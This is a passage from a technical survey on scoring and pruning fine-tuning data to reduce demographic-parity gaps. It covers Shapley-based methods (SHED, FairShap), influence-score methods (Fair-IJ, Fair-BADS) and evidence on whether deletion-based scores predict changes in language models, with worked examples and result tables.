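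One pass takes $3{,}000/60 = 50$ fine-tunings, so ten passes take about 500. Each fine-tuning uses only around 1,500 examples on average, but together they process about 765,000. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full 70,000 instructions for three epochs processes 210,000. Selecting the data therefore takes more than three times as much training as using all of it, and is worthwhile only if the chosen subset is used to train several models, or if a small model is used to select data for a much larger one.

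The scores are also coarse. Each measurement mixes a proxy's effect with those of 59 others, and ten passes do not separate them well. If the effects added up, the groups were random each time and the measurements were perfect, the correlation between estimated and true scores would be $1/\sqrt{1 + 59/10}$, or about 0.38. He and colleagues found that more than ten passes did not noticeably improve the selected datasets, so coarse scores were apparently good enough for accuracy.

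The proxies' scores may not be accurate enough for parity, because the gap is noisy. If a change in the gap has a standard error of 0.013, a proxy's score has a standard error of about 0.00007 after ten passes. That is larger than the average score, which is 0.00003 when the whole pool reduces the gap by 0.10.

### Accuracy and transfer in 2024

He et al. tested SHED on two pools: about 99,800 questions from MMLU and the 70,000 instructions in the WizardLM dataset. They used LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, so the results are mostly of historical interest. With 10,000 examples from the MMLU pool, taking the best clusters first gave 44.80% on the MMLU test, compared with 38.94% for a random 10,000 and 45.56% for the entire pool. With 10,000 examples from WizardLM, the method scored 35.43% and random selection scored 33.12%.

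These figures probably overstate SHED's benefit, since SHED used part of the MMLU test set to select the data. It did not use ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. On that test, SHED beat random selection by 2.0 points with the MMLU pool and 3.5 points with WizardLM, so some of the benefit was real.

He and colleagues then fine-tuned other models on the subsets they had chosen with LLaMA-7B. The table shows MMLU scores for the subsets built from the best clusters first, one with 10,000 examples from the MMLU pool and one with 4,000 from WizardLM.

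| Model | Pool | Whole pool | Random subset | SHED subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | MMLU | 53.22 | 50.04 | 52.95 |
| LLaMA-13B | WizardLM | 45.63 | 45.77 | 45.93 |
| Vicuna-7B | MMLU | 49.70 | 48.43 | 50.01 |
| Vicuna-7B | WizardLM | 45.56 | 45.71 | 47.19 |
| GPT-2 | MMLU | 24.22 | 23.74 | 26.89 |
| GPT-2 | WizardLM | 26.19 | 25.07 | 26.76 |

The SHED subset beat the random one in every comparison, but by only 0.16 points for LLaMA-13B with WizardLM. The GPT-2 rows mean very little, because MMLU questions have four options and guessing scores 25%. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-7B are also closely related to the model that chose the data, so their results are little evidence of transfer to an unrelated model.

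All of this concerns accuracy. The one-paragraph proposal on parity includes no experiment, and no one seems to have tested it since, so it is also unknown whether a parity gain would transfer between models.

### Three clusters that overshoot

A small example shows what can go wrong when the same procedure uses the parity value function. Suppose a model starts with a signed gap of +0.10 in favour of men. Clusters A and B each shift the gap by −0.10 and cluster C shifts it by +0.05, and the shifts add up. With $v$ equal to minus the absolute gap, the possible training sets look like this:

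| Clusters in the training set | Signed gap | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0 | 0 |
| C alone | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| A and B | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| A and C, or B and C | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| A, B and C | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The three clusters can join in six orders. In two of them, A comes first and adds 0.10. In one, it comes after B alone and subtracts 0.10, because B has already closed the gap. In another, it comes after C alone and adds 0.10. In the last two, it comes after both and adds nothing, because it turns a gap of +0.05 into one of −0.05. A's average contribution is therefore $0.20/6 \approx +0.033$. By symmetry, B also scores +0.033, and the same calculation gives C −0.017.

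An engineer who takes the two highest-scoring clusters gets A and B. The gap is then −0.10, as large as at the start but now in favour of women. A alone would have closed it. If the engineer needs two clusters, for instance to have enough data, A and B are the worst of the three possible pairs. Adding C, the only cluster with a negative score, to A and B would halve the gap.

The Shapley values are correct, but each one averages a cluster's effect over every set of clusters it might join, while the engineer is adding to one particular set. Once A is in that set, adding B is harmful. The engineer can avoid this by measuring the gap again after each addition and stopping, or changing direction, when it reaches zero. In SHED, a subset of 4,000 WizardLM instructions would come from roughly 170 clusters, which gives the engineer many chances to overshoot zero.

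Testing every remaining cluster before each addition would take thousands of training runs. One can instead use the scores to choose the next ten clusters, add them, fine-tune once and measure the result. For 170 clusters, this takes only 17 more runs.

### When a ranking is safe

Taking the top scores can also fail for objectives other than parity. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that, unless the value function is restricted, Shapley values can be no better than guessing at identifying the better of two training sets. A value function assigns a value to each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets of a pool of $n$ examples, but the pool has only $n$ scores, so many different value functions produce the same scores.

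They illustrate this with three clients who supply data to a model. The evaluation cases come in equal parts from three sources. In one scenario, each client holds data from a different source, so any two clients together give an accuracy of 2/3. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from the same two sources and client 3 has data from the third. Clients 1 and 2 together still give 2/3, but clients 1 and 3 together give an accuracy of 1. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios, so client 1 cannot tell from the values whether client 3 would be a better partner than client 2.

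This is a worst case, and real value functions are easier to work with. Wang and colleagues also proved that taking the top scores is optimal when the value of a subset depends on a simple sum of its members' weights and never falls as the sum rises. In the three-cluster example, $v$ equals $-|0.10 + \text{total shift}|$, so it depends on such a sum, but it rises as the total shift goes from zero to −0.10 and falls beyond that. If no combination of clusters could push the gap past zero, taking the top scores would be optimal. With a starting gap of 0.50, for example, the engineer could safely take A and B.

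*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, NASH, that avoids the problem for accuracy. NASH gives each training example a separate Shapley value for every evaluation case, measuring how much the example helps the model get that case right. This needs no extra training, because each trained model has already been tested on every case. NASH then builds the subset one example at a time. At each step it adds up the chosen examples' values for each case and applies a function that flattens as the total grows, so an example adds little to the score if it helps with a case the model probably already gets right. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples with 5,000 evaluation cases took 53 seconds.

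The experiments used logistic regression on tabular data, and BERT and Llama-2-7B on text classification. At every subset size, NASH beat the ordinary Shapley ranking, which was sometimes worse than random selection.

Combining scores only after the selection is under way suits parity well. An engineer could use the same 500 models to compute two Shapley scores for each cluster, one for its effect on the men's positive prediction rate and one for its effect on the women's. The engineer would add each set of scores over the chosen clusters and take the absolute difference only at the end. In the example, the signed scores would be −0.10, −0.10 and +0.05, which would make it clear that A alone is enough. Tian and colleagues tested only accuracy and similar performance measures, so this version is untried. Real effects will not add up exactly, so the engineer would still need to measure again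 during selection.

### From scores to sampling probabilities

Drawing from all the clusters at random is the gentler of SHED's two sampling methods. The probability of drawing from cluster $i$ is a softmax of the scores,

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{f S_i}}{\sum_j e^{f S_j}},$$

where a larger factor $f$ favours the high scorers more strongly. He and colleagues set $f = 1$.

When gaps are expressed as fractions, this factor barely changes the sampling probabilities. The three clusters with scores of +0.033, +0.033 and −0.017 get probabilities of 33.9%, 33.9% and 32.2%. With more clusters, the differences are even smaller. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) notes that individual Shapley values typically shrink in proportion as the dataset grows. Since the gap cannot improve by more than 1, the average score of 3,000 proxies is at most 0.00033. A proxy with ten times that score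 would be only 0.3% more likely to supply an example than a proxy with a score of zero.

The probabilities depend on the unit of the scores, although they should not. If the engineer writes the same three scores in percentage points, the probabilities become 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.3%. It is better to divide the scores by their standard deviation first. Then $f = 1$ always means that a cluster one standard deviation above the average has 2.7 times the probability of an average one, and the three clusters get 47%, 47% and 6%. Rescaling can magnify noise as well as real differences, so it is worth doing only if the ranking stays roughly the same when the engineer computes the scores again.

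Softmax sampling reached 43.87% accuracy with 10,000 examples from the MMLU pool, nearly five points better than random selection. By the same arithmetic, if He and colleagues wrote accuracy as a fraction, their sampling was practically uniform across clusters, and the clusters' scores contributed little to this improvement. It may have come from the clustering itself, which gives a cluster of five unusual questions the same chance of being sampled as a cluster of a hundred similar ones.

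### FairShap's nearest-neighbour shortcut

FairShap, the method of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, needs no retraining because it replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by a vote among the $K$ most similar training examples. A fast formula gives the exact Shapley values for this classifier.

For each evaluation case $j$, FairShap sorts the $N$ training examples from nearest to farthest. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th nearest example has the same label as case $j$, and 0 if not. The calculation starts with the farthest example and works inwards:

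$$\Phi_{N,j} = \frac{m_N}{N}, \qquad \Phi_{i,j} = \Phi_{i+1,j} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{\max(K, i)}.$$

Each $\Phi_{i,j}$ is the contribution of training example $i$ to the correct classification of case $j$. For example, suppose the evaluation case is a qualified woman's CV, $K = 1$, and there are three training CVs, of which the nearest is qualified, the next unqualified and the farthest qualified. The farthest gets $1/3$, the middle one gets $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$, and the nearest gets $-1/6 + 1 = 5/6$. The three values sum to 1 because the classifier gets this case right.

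An example's score for equality of opportunity is its mean value over all the qualified women minus its mean value over all the qualified men. A similar calculation with the unqualified cases gives a score for equalized odds. FairShap took about 13 seconds on a laptop processor for the Census Income data, which has 34,000 training rows.

FairShap does not score demographic parity, but its formula extends to it easily. The engineer sets $m_i$ to 1 whenever training example $i$ has the positive label, regardless of the label of evaluation case $j$, so the evaluation cases don't need true labels. Each value then measures how much a training example pushes a case towards a positive prediction. The example's average value over the men minus its average over the women is its score for the signed parity gap.

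The training examples need labels of the same kind as the model's decisions, such as CVs marked "shortlist" or "reject". The method would not work on a pool of general instructions, because a recipe, for example, has no label that could count as a vote on a CV. The Shapley values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier. For a fine-tuned language model, they are a guess based on which texts have similar embeddings.

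### FairShap's results

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver tested FairShap mainly as a way to weight training data for gradient-boosted decision trees. The table shows the equalized-odds gap, averaged over 50 random data splits, for trees trained without weights, with Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, and with weights based on FairShap's equalized-odds scores.

| Dataset and attribute | No weights | Reweighing | FairShap |
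|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.002 |
| German Credit, age | 0.345 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Census Income, sex | 0.278 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Census Income, race | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.199 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.218 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Reweighing did about as well as FairShap on the two larger datasets, although it is simpler and needs only a count of each combination of group and label. FairShap was clearly better on German Credit, which has just 1,000 rows, but it also reduced performance more there. With sex as the attribute, macro-F1 was 0.477 with FairShap and 0.514 with reweighing.

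They also pruned the training data, removing the lowest-scoring 0.5% of rows at a time until 15% were gone and training a new classifier at each step, 45,000 in all. Removing about 5% of the rows from COMPAS, or 10% from German Credit, was enough to make the classifiers significantly fairer while keeping performance competitive. Pruning by influence functions, which estimate an example's effect without retraining, worked well on Census Income and poorly on the other two. These experiments are the closest existing evidence for pruning by a fairness Shapley value, but they used small tabular datasets and criteria other than demographic parity.

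In the experiment on recognising sex from faces, using Shapley values for a fairness objective reduced the difference in true positive rates from 0.26 to 0.03. Using Shapley values for plain accuracy, computed on the same balanced evaluation set, already reduced it to 0.09. About three quarters of the improvement therefore required no fairness objective, only an evaluation set that represented men and women equally well. Tests of a parity score should include an accuracy score on the same evaluation set as a comparison.

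A tabular method with almost the same name, *FairSHAP* (2025), also uses Shapley values and reports demographic parity, but it changes feature values in the training rows instead of selecting rows.

### How stable the scores are

A score is useful for pruning only if recomputing it gives a similar result, which often doesn't happen with neural networks. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) estimated Shapley values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038, so the rankings were almost unrelated. Fewer than 10% of the images ranked in the top half, or in any smaller top group, were there in all five runs. Even the scores of mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of correctly labelled ones.

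That experiment scored single images with accuracy as the value function. Scoring clusters should work better if the members of each cluster have similar effects, but SHED scores each cluster from one proxy, so it doesn't benefit from averaging over the members.

Wang and Jia recommend replacing the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight. They proved that, within a broad family of such scores, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise before two examples with clearly different values swap ranks. Its drawback for pruning is that nearly all subsets of a large pool contain about half the pool's examples, so it mostly measures what an example adds to a set of that size. Someone who wants to keep 5% of the pool is more interested in what an example adds to a small set. Consistent with this, Tian and colleagues found that scores with more weight on small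 subsets could have an advantage when the selection was very small.

Shapley values are attractive partly because they guarantee identical examples equal values, but this holds only when the values are computed exactly. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that sampling error can give identical examples different estimates. A pruning rule might then keep one copy and discard the other. SHED avoids this because identical texts always fall in the same cluster. The paper also suggests using more of the available computation on examples whose contribution varies a lot with the order in which examples are added. Under a parity objective, many clusters will vary in this way, because they help before the gap closes and harm afterwards.

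Routine choices in preparing the data can also affect the scores. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, deleted entries from nine tabular datasets, filled the gaps using twelve common methods and recomputed the scores. On a contraceptive-choice dataset, the rankings from two of these methods had a correlation of only 0.32. The Banzhaf value was unstable here too.

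They also found that pruning for accuracy affects groups differently. Removing the 20% of examples with the lowest accuracy scores made the classes less balanced in most of the datasets. In German Credit, the share of women tended to shrink as more low-scoring rows were removed, and the equalized-odds gap typically did not improve. A team that prunes for accuracy first and considers fairness later may already have removed examples it needs.

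FairShap's scores depend on its evaluation cases but not on random seeds, because it does not train a neural network to compute them. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the features of evaluation cases and computed nearest-neighbour Shapley values before and after. On both tabular datasets and embedded newsgroup posts, the noise changed which training examples were nearest, and the values moved towards zero.

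If all the evaluation cases are equally noisy, the shift may not affect a ranking much. But it could distort a fairness score if one group's cases are noisier than the other's. Suppose most of the women's CVs in an evaluation set are machine translations and most of the men's are originals. The women's values would then shrink more, and the difference between the groups would partly reflect translation quality. Shen and colleagues did not test this, but an engineer could check for it by adding noise to one group's cases and seeing whether the ranking changes.

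### Rare examples and proxies

He et al. acknowledge that clusters and proxies may overlook rare but important examples, but they did not measure this limitation. For example, if a pool contains five stories about female surgeons, they will probably end up in a cluster of hospital stories. The proxy is the example nearest the cluster's centre, most likely an ordinary hospital story, and the five stories get its score whatever their own effect on the gap.

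The problem is worse when selecting for demographic parity, because sentence embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. Two stories that differ only in "he" and "she" have nearly the same embedding and will usually share a cluster, but one may widen the gap between groups while the other narrows it. Giving both the same score hides the difference that the selection is supposed to find.

Using more clusters would help a little but require proportionately more training runs. In the accuracy experiments, the benefit levelled off at around 950 clusters for the MMLU pool and 800 for WizardLM, but these figures may not apply to parity scores. A more direct remedy is to split each cluster by the gender of the people its texts mention, with a third part for texts that mention nobody. Each part would have its own proxy. The hospital cluster would then have separate scores for its stories about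 men and about women, although five female surgeons could still have little effect on a score they share with fifty female nurses.

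## Scoring single examples by their influence on the gap

SHED fine-tunes a model about 500 times to score its clusters. Influence scores need only one trained model, because they use its gradients to estimate how the parity gap would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Each example also gets its own score instead of sharing its cluster's, so two hospital stories that differ only in "he" and "she" can be scored differently.

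### From a small change in weight to a score

Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\theta).$$

In instruction tuning, the loss $\ell_j$ is high when the model gives the response to instruction $j$ a low probability. Now give example $i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$. The gradient of this sum is zero at the new minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

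$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + g_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Multiplying by the gradient of the gap $G$ gives the influence score:

$$I_i = -\nabla G^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

$G$ has to be the smooth gap, computed from average probabilities, because hard decisions have no useful gradient.

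The vector $g_i$ points in the direction in which the loss on the example rises fastest. Training pushes the parameters the other way, hence the minus sign. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters. One example can shift them a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by $\nabla G$ converts the change in the parameters into a change in the gap.

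A positive score means extra weight on the example widens the gap. Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in the gap is $-I_i/N$.

Suppose a CV screener has two parameters, one for years of experience and one for an unbroken career. The gradient of the gap is $(0.1, 0.5)$, and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.25. One training example is a rejected applicant with a career break. Its loss gradient is $(0, -0.4)$, so training on it raises the second parameter. Its score is $0.5 \times 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8$, and with 1,000 training examples, deleting it should narrow the gap by 0.0008. Without the Hessian, the score would be 0.2.

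A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which nobody can store, let alone invert. Even an approximate method would be expensive if it had to compute $H^{-1}g_i$ for every example. But the Hessian is symmetric, so the same score is

$$I_i = -g_i^{\top} r, \qquad r = H^{-1}\nabla G,$$

and $r$ is the same for the whole dataset. An engineer computes it once, and each example then needs only its own gradient and one dot product. In the two-parameter screener, $r = (0.1, 2)$.

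The gradient $g_i$ does not depend on a group label, and a training example has a loss gradient whether it is a recipe or a CV. Influence scores therefore suit a general instruction pool better than FairShap, which needs every training example to have a label that can count as a vote.

### Fair-IJ

Sattigeri and colleagues turned this score into a method called Fair-IJ. The letters stand for "infinitesimal jackknife", a statistical term for this kind of approximation. It works as follows:

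1. Train a classifier on all the data in the usual way.
2. Score every training example by its influence on the gap in the evaluation set.
3. Rank the examples and mark the $k$ with the highest positive scores.
4. Instead of retraining without them, add the predicted effect of their removal to the parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{fair}} = \hat\theta + c \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{top } k} H^{-1} g_m.$$

5. Try 40 values of $k$ between 0 and 2,000, and seven values of $c$, and keep those that give the smallest gap on the evaluation set.

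The constant $c$ is necessary because the method approximates the inverse Hessian from first derivatives alone. This saves a lot of computation, but the result is correct only up to an unknown scale. The scale matters when editing parameters but not when ranking examples.

Sattigeri and colleagues prove that under the linear approximation, where the effects of deletions add up, the best choice is to drop every example with a positive score. In practice, they got smaller gaps by dropping only the $k$ examples with the highest scores. One reason is that the approximation gets worse as more examples are dropped. Another is that dropping every example with a positive score can push the gap past zero, as it can with Shapley scores. If the gap is 0.15 and the positive scores add up to a predicted reduction of 0.40, the predicted gap after dropping them all is −0.25. Choosing $k$ on the evaluation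 set guards against this.

Another variant dropped only examples that increased both the gap and the loss on the evaluation set. This should have protected accuracy, but early experiments showed no consistent benefit.

Fair-IJ can contribute only a limited amount to data pruning, partly because it removes very little data, at most 2,000 of 269,038 training examples (0.7%) in the largest experiment. Its influence scores also describe an example's effect only when nearly all the other examples stay, whereas a Shapley value averages that effect over small and large training sets. The scores therefore don't describe a change as large as keeping only 5% of a pool.

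The other limitation is that the published results come from edited models. Because $c$ is chosen to minimize the gap, the edit may change the model more or less than deleting those examples would. A model retrained on the remaining data could have a different gap, so the results support the edit more directly than the pruned dataset.

### Results with BERT and T5

The main experiment on text used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. The two groups were comments annotated as being about Muslims and all other comments. The positive prediction, "toxic", is the unfavourable one here.

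Most of the classifiers used BERT, a 2018 language model, with its parameters frozen. Only a small added part was trained, either a linear layer, a stack of layers, or a few "trigger tokens" (trainable vectors placed in the input). Sattigeri and colleagues repeated the trigger-token experiments with T5, a larger model.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy before | Gap before | Balanced accuracy after | Gap after |
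|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, linear layer | 58.4 | 0.246 | 57.1 | 0.011 |
| BERT, several layers | 59.3 | 0.261 | 58.6 | 0.008 |
| BERT, 4 trigger tokens | 57.5 | 0.268 | 55.2 | 0.042 |
| BERT, 10 trigger tokens | 58.3 | 0.234 | 56.6 | 0.089 |
| T5, 4 trigger tokens | 59.9 | 0.170 | 55.2 | 0.008 |
| T5, 10 trigger tokens | 59.3 | 0.158 | 54.9 | 0.004 |

The gaps shrink sharply, but none of these classifiers was good to begin with, and random guessing scores 50. At a score of 58.4, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by only 0.168, so a classifier might catch 47% of toxic comments while flagging 30% of harmless ones. The linear classifier lost about 15% of its advantage over random guessing, and the two T5 classifiers in the table lost nearly half of theirs.

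Even a weak classifier can be evidence that the scores contain useful information. A crude way to close a gap is to replace some decisions with coin flips, which shrinks the gap and the classifier's accuracy above chance in the same proportion. Reducing the gap from 0.246 to 0.011 this way would require randomising about 96% of the decisions, and balanced accuracy would fall to 50.4, whereas Fair-IJ kept it at 57.1.

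However, the experiment tells us little about how much accuracy a good classifier would lose by reaching parity. If the linear classifier had the same error rates for both groups, its gap could not exceed 0.168, the difference between its true and false positive rates. Its gap of 0.246 must therefore come partly from unequal error rates, which a better model might fix without losing accuracy. A highly accurate classifier would have a gap almost as large as the difference in base rates, and it could reach parity only by misclassifying examples it would otherwise get right.

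A small neural network trained on tabular data about people showed similar reductions. After an edit based on the 500 most influential training rows, the gap between men and women on Census Income fell from 0.18 to 0.01. The gap between Black and white Californians in predictions of public health insurance fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

### Fair-IJ against a fairness penalty

The obvious alternative to removing data is to keep it all and add the smooth gap, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the training loss. With several layers on BERT and $\lambda = 1$, this penalty reduced the gap to 0.054 at a balanced accuracy of 58.2. Fair-IJ did better on both measures, with a gap of 0.008 and a balanced accuracy of 58.6.

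The comparison is less clear for the linear layer, because Sattigeri and colleagues report two results for the penalty in the same setting. The penalty leaves a gap of 0.185 at a balanced accuracy of 57.5 in the main text, and a gap of 0.071 at 56.9 in the appendix. Fair-IJ leaves a much smaller gap of 0.011, with a balanced accuracy of 57.1, slightly below the main-text figure for the penalty.

Still, the comparison somewhat favored Fair-IJ, because its $k$ and $c$ could be tuned over many values to minimize the gap, while the CivilComments results cover only two penalty strengths, 0.2 and 1. A stronger penalty might have closed more of the gap. Fair-IJ had almost no advantage when the aim was equalized odds. With the linear layer, the disparity was 0.125 for Fair-IJ and 0.133 for the penalty. On the tabular datasets, combining the two approaches by training the edited model further with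 a fairness penalty often gave a better compromise than the penalty alone.

### Removing examples with little influence

Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, do almost the reverse of Fair-IJ. They remove the examples with the least influence on fairness and then train on the rest with a parity penalty.

The two methods use the word "influence" for different things. Fair-IJ estimates what an example's own loss does to the gap. Wang and colleagues estimate what the penalty can achieve by acting on the example. Up to a constant, their score for training example $i$ is

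$$S_i \propto a_i \sum_j a_j\, \Theta(x_i, x_j),$$

where $a$ is $+1$ for the favoured group and $-1$ for the other. $\Theta(x_i, x_j)$ is the dot product of the gradients of the model's outputs on the two examples, and it is large when a push on one output also moves the other. For a man in the favoured group, the penalty pushes the output down. If this mostly lowers the outputs for other men, it narrows the gap and the score is high. If it lowers the outputs for women just as much, it achieves nothing and the score is near zero.

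This formula uses the example's group but not its label. Every training example therefore needs a group label, and a wrongly rejected woman and a rightly rejected one with the same CV get the same score. The score follows a single step of training, so it needs no Hessian and is fast to compute. Scoring the training images in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces, took under ten minutes.

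Wang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data, comparing it with random pruning and with pruning by influence on accuracy. They trained the final model with the same parity penalty in all three cases, so the comparisons isolate the effect of the choice of examples.

On Census Income, which they call Adult, they first resampled the rows to balance labels and sexes. As long as more than 20% of the data remained, a small neural network was about as accurate after fairness pruning as after accuracy pruning. When less than 40% remained, fairness pruning also gave a much smaller gap, so the best compromise was to keep between 20% and 40%. Below 10%, the gap rose sharply again, probably because the remaining data held too little information.

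On CelebA, an image classifier predicted whether a person was smiling, with gender as the protected attribute. The gap fell steadily as the dataset shrank, and accuracy held up until about 20% remained and then dropped sharply. Pruning this dataset could unbalance the groups, since 17 of the 20 lowest-scoring images showed men, compared with 9 of the 20 highest-scoring. Forty images are too few to establish whether it does, but counting the groups after each round of pruning is easy.

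The third dataset was Jigsaw, a set of comments rated for toxicity. Race was the protected attribute, and the classifier was a small network on top of BERT's representations. Fairness pruning did about as well as the penalty applied to the full data, with less variation between runs. But when less than 20% of the data was left, classifiers trained on fairness-pruned data or random subsets stopped making informative predictions, while pruning by accuracy still kept accuracy fairly high. A small gap is worthless when the predictions are uninformative, as it is for a classifier that always makes the same prediction. This is the text result most relevant to language models, and it is a reason not to prune heavily by fairness alone.

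### Learning the weights during training

Both methods score the examples once, after a first round of training. Fair-BADS, from *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), instead learns a weight for each example while the model trains. It is a Bayesian method that treats the model's parameters and the example weights as unknown and estimates a probability distribution over both.

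A combination of parameters and weights is more probable when the model fits the weighted training examples, the model also fits a small trusted dataset whose labels do not depend on group membership, and the average weight is near a chosen target. The experiments set this target to 0.005, so most examples count for very little.

Fair-BADS represents each group's distribution with 20 copies of the model and their example weights. Training alternates between improving these copies and pulling every group's distribution towards a shared centre. The idea is that a group with prejudiced labels would otherwise lead to different parameters. Neither step measures the parity gap, and the Fair-BADS theorem bounds differences in average loss between groups, so the method is less closely connected to demographic parity than Fair-IJ is.

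Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers on three datasets of faces after corrupting some labels in a group-dependent way. With the stronger corruption on LFW-A, where the task was to predict gender and the protected attribute was heavy makeup, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 0.821 and a demographic-parity difference of 0.273. One version of Fair-BADS improved these to 0.859 and 0.162. An earlier Bayesian method without the fairness component reached 0.834 and 0.217, so about half of the fairness gain came from learning weights with a trusted dataset. On UTKFace with mild corruption, the same version of Fair-BADS and ordinary training both had a difference of 0.062.

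Predictions from CLIP, a general image-and-text model, can replace the trusted dataset. With them, the LFW-A difference was still only 0.192. Two other requirements are awkward for instruction tuning. Every training example needs a group, and the method needs 40 copies of the trainable parameters for two groups. Small adapters would make that many copies practical, but the method has not been tested on text.

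### Do the scores predict deletion in large language models?

The derivation of the influence score assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. A convex classifier such as a regularised logistic regression meets both conditions. Large language models generally meet neither, because engineers stop training early and the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions.

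Engineers can adjust the Hessian to make it invertible, but *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that after the usual adjustments, the score no longer estimates the effect of deleting an example and retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge to training sentences, interprets the scores more modestly, as how an already trained model would respond to extra weight on a sentence. This is roughly what would happen if training continued from the current parameters with a penalty for moving far from them. That interpretation suits Fair-IJ's edit better than pruning followed by a new fine-tuning run.

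The effect of deleting one example is hard to measure because it is small compared with the randomness of training. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on GPT2-small with only 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models with one sequence missing, keeping the starting parameters and data order the same. Checking 50 deletions thus took 2,550 training runs. Deleting examples one at a time can also fail to show their combined effect. If a hundred similar hiring decisions teach a model the same prejudice, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

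*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) observes that existing predictions of how a model will change when training data is deleted often correlate only weakly with the actual change. It proposes a method with a guaranteed error bound $\varepsilon$, but the number of trained models that must be stored grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an error of 0.01, which is about the precision a parity experiment needs, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000.

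Influence scores help with data selection if removing high-scoring examples works better than removing random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer an unanswerable question. They scored the fine-tuning examples by their influence on the probability of 300 abstaining responses, took the 2.5% at either end of the ranking, and retrained each base model with those examples deleted or counted twice.

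Neither change worked reliably better than making the same change to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. In a further experiment on refusing harmful requests, OLMo2-7B scored 0.792 on one benchmark before any intervention. Deleting either the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal or those that supposedly discouraged it gave a score of 0.784.

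However, when Luo and colleagues kept the instructions in the selected examples and rewrote the responses to encourage or discourage abstention, the models shifted strongly in the intended direction, and by more than when they rewrote random examples. The scores had therefore identified examples where a different response would matter, even though deleting the existing response did not. This is of limited help for parity. An abstaining response is easy to write, but a parity gap exists only across a set of decisions, not in any single response.

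Rosser and Lee (2026) report a similar failure in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They studied habits that OLMo models acquire in fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling people that their feelings are valid. Removing the examples that seemed responsible often had very little effect. In a quick replication, a commenter on the post found that removing bold type from the right examples did help, but could not reproduce the original difference in bolding between the models. The replication is therefore weak evidence, though it fits the pattern that editing responses works when deleting them does not.

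Different methods also produce conflicting scores. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Full rankings of the training data differed widely between these types. One method's scores predicted which of two examples another method would rank higher with consistently more than 75% accuracy only when both methods were of the same type (guessing gives 50%). An engineer without the compute for gradients should therefore not expect embedding similarity to reproduce an influence ranking. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models, so their comparison does not show which ranking is closest to the truth.

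### Scoring against a concept

Deletion does work in some settings. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each made up half of harmless examples and half of bad medical advice, insecure code, offensive opinions or faulty arithmetic. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For every dataset, removing the examples with the highest influence scores and retraining clearly reduced the bad behaviour.

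The composition of the data probably explains much of the difference from Luo and colleagues' result. When half of a dataset teaches a behaviour and the other half does not, a score only has to separate two distinct kinds of example. In an ordinary instruction dataset, the information that teaches the behaviour is spread out and repeated across many examples. A pool with thousands of biased hiring decisions would resemble the half-and-half dataset, while a pool of recipes, code and essays would resemble the ordinary one.

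Kowal and colleagues also changed what the score measures. Ordinary influence scores for language models usually start from the loss on a particular answer, and they tend to favour training examples with the same words. Concept influence replaces that answer with a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil":

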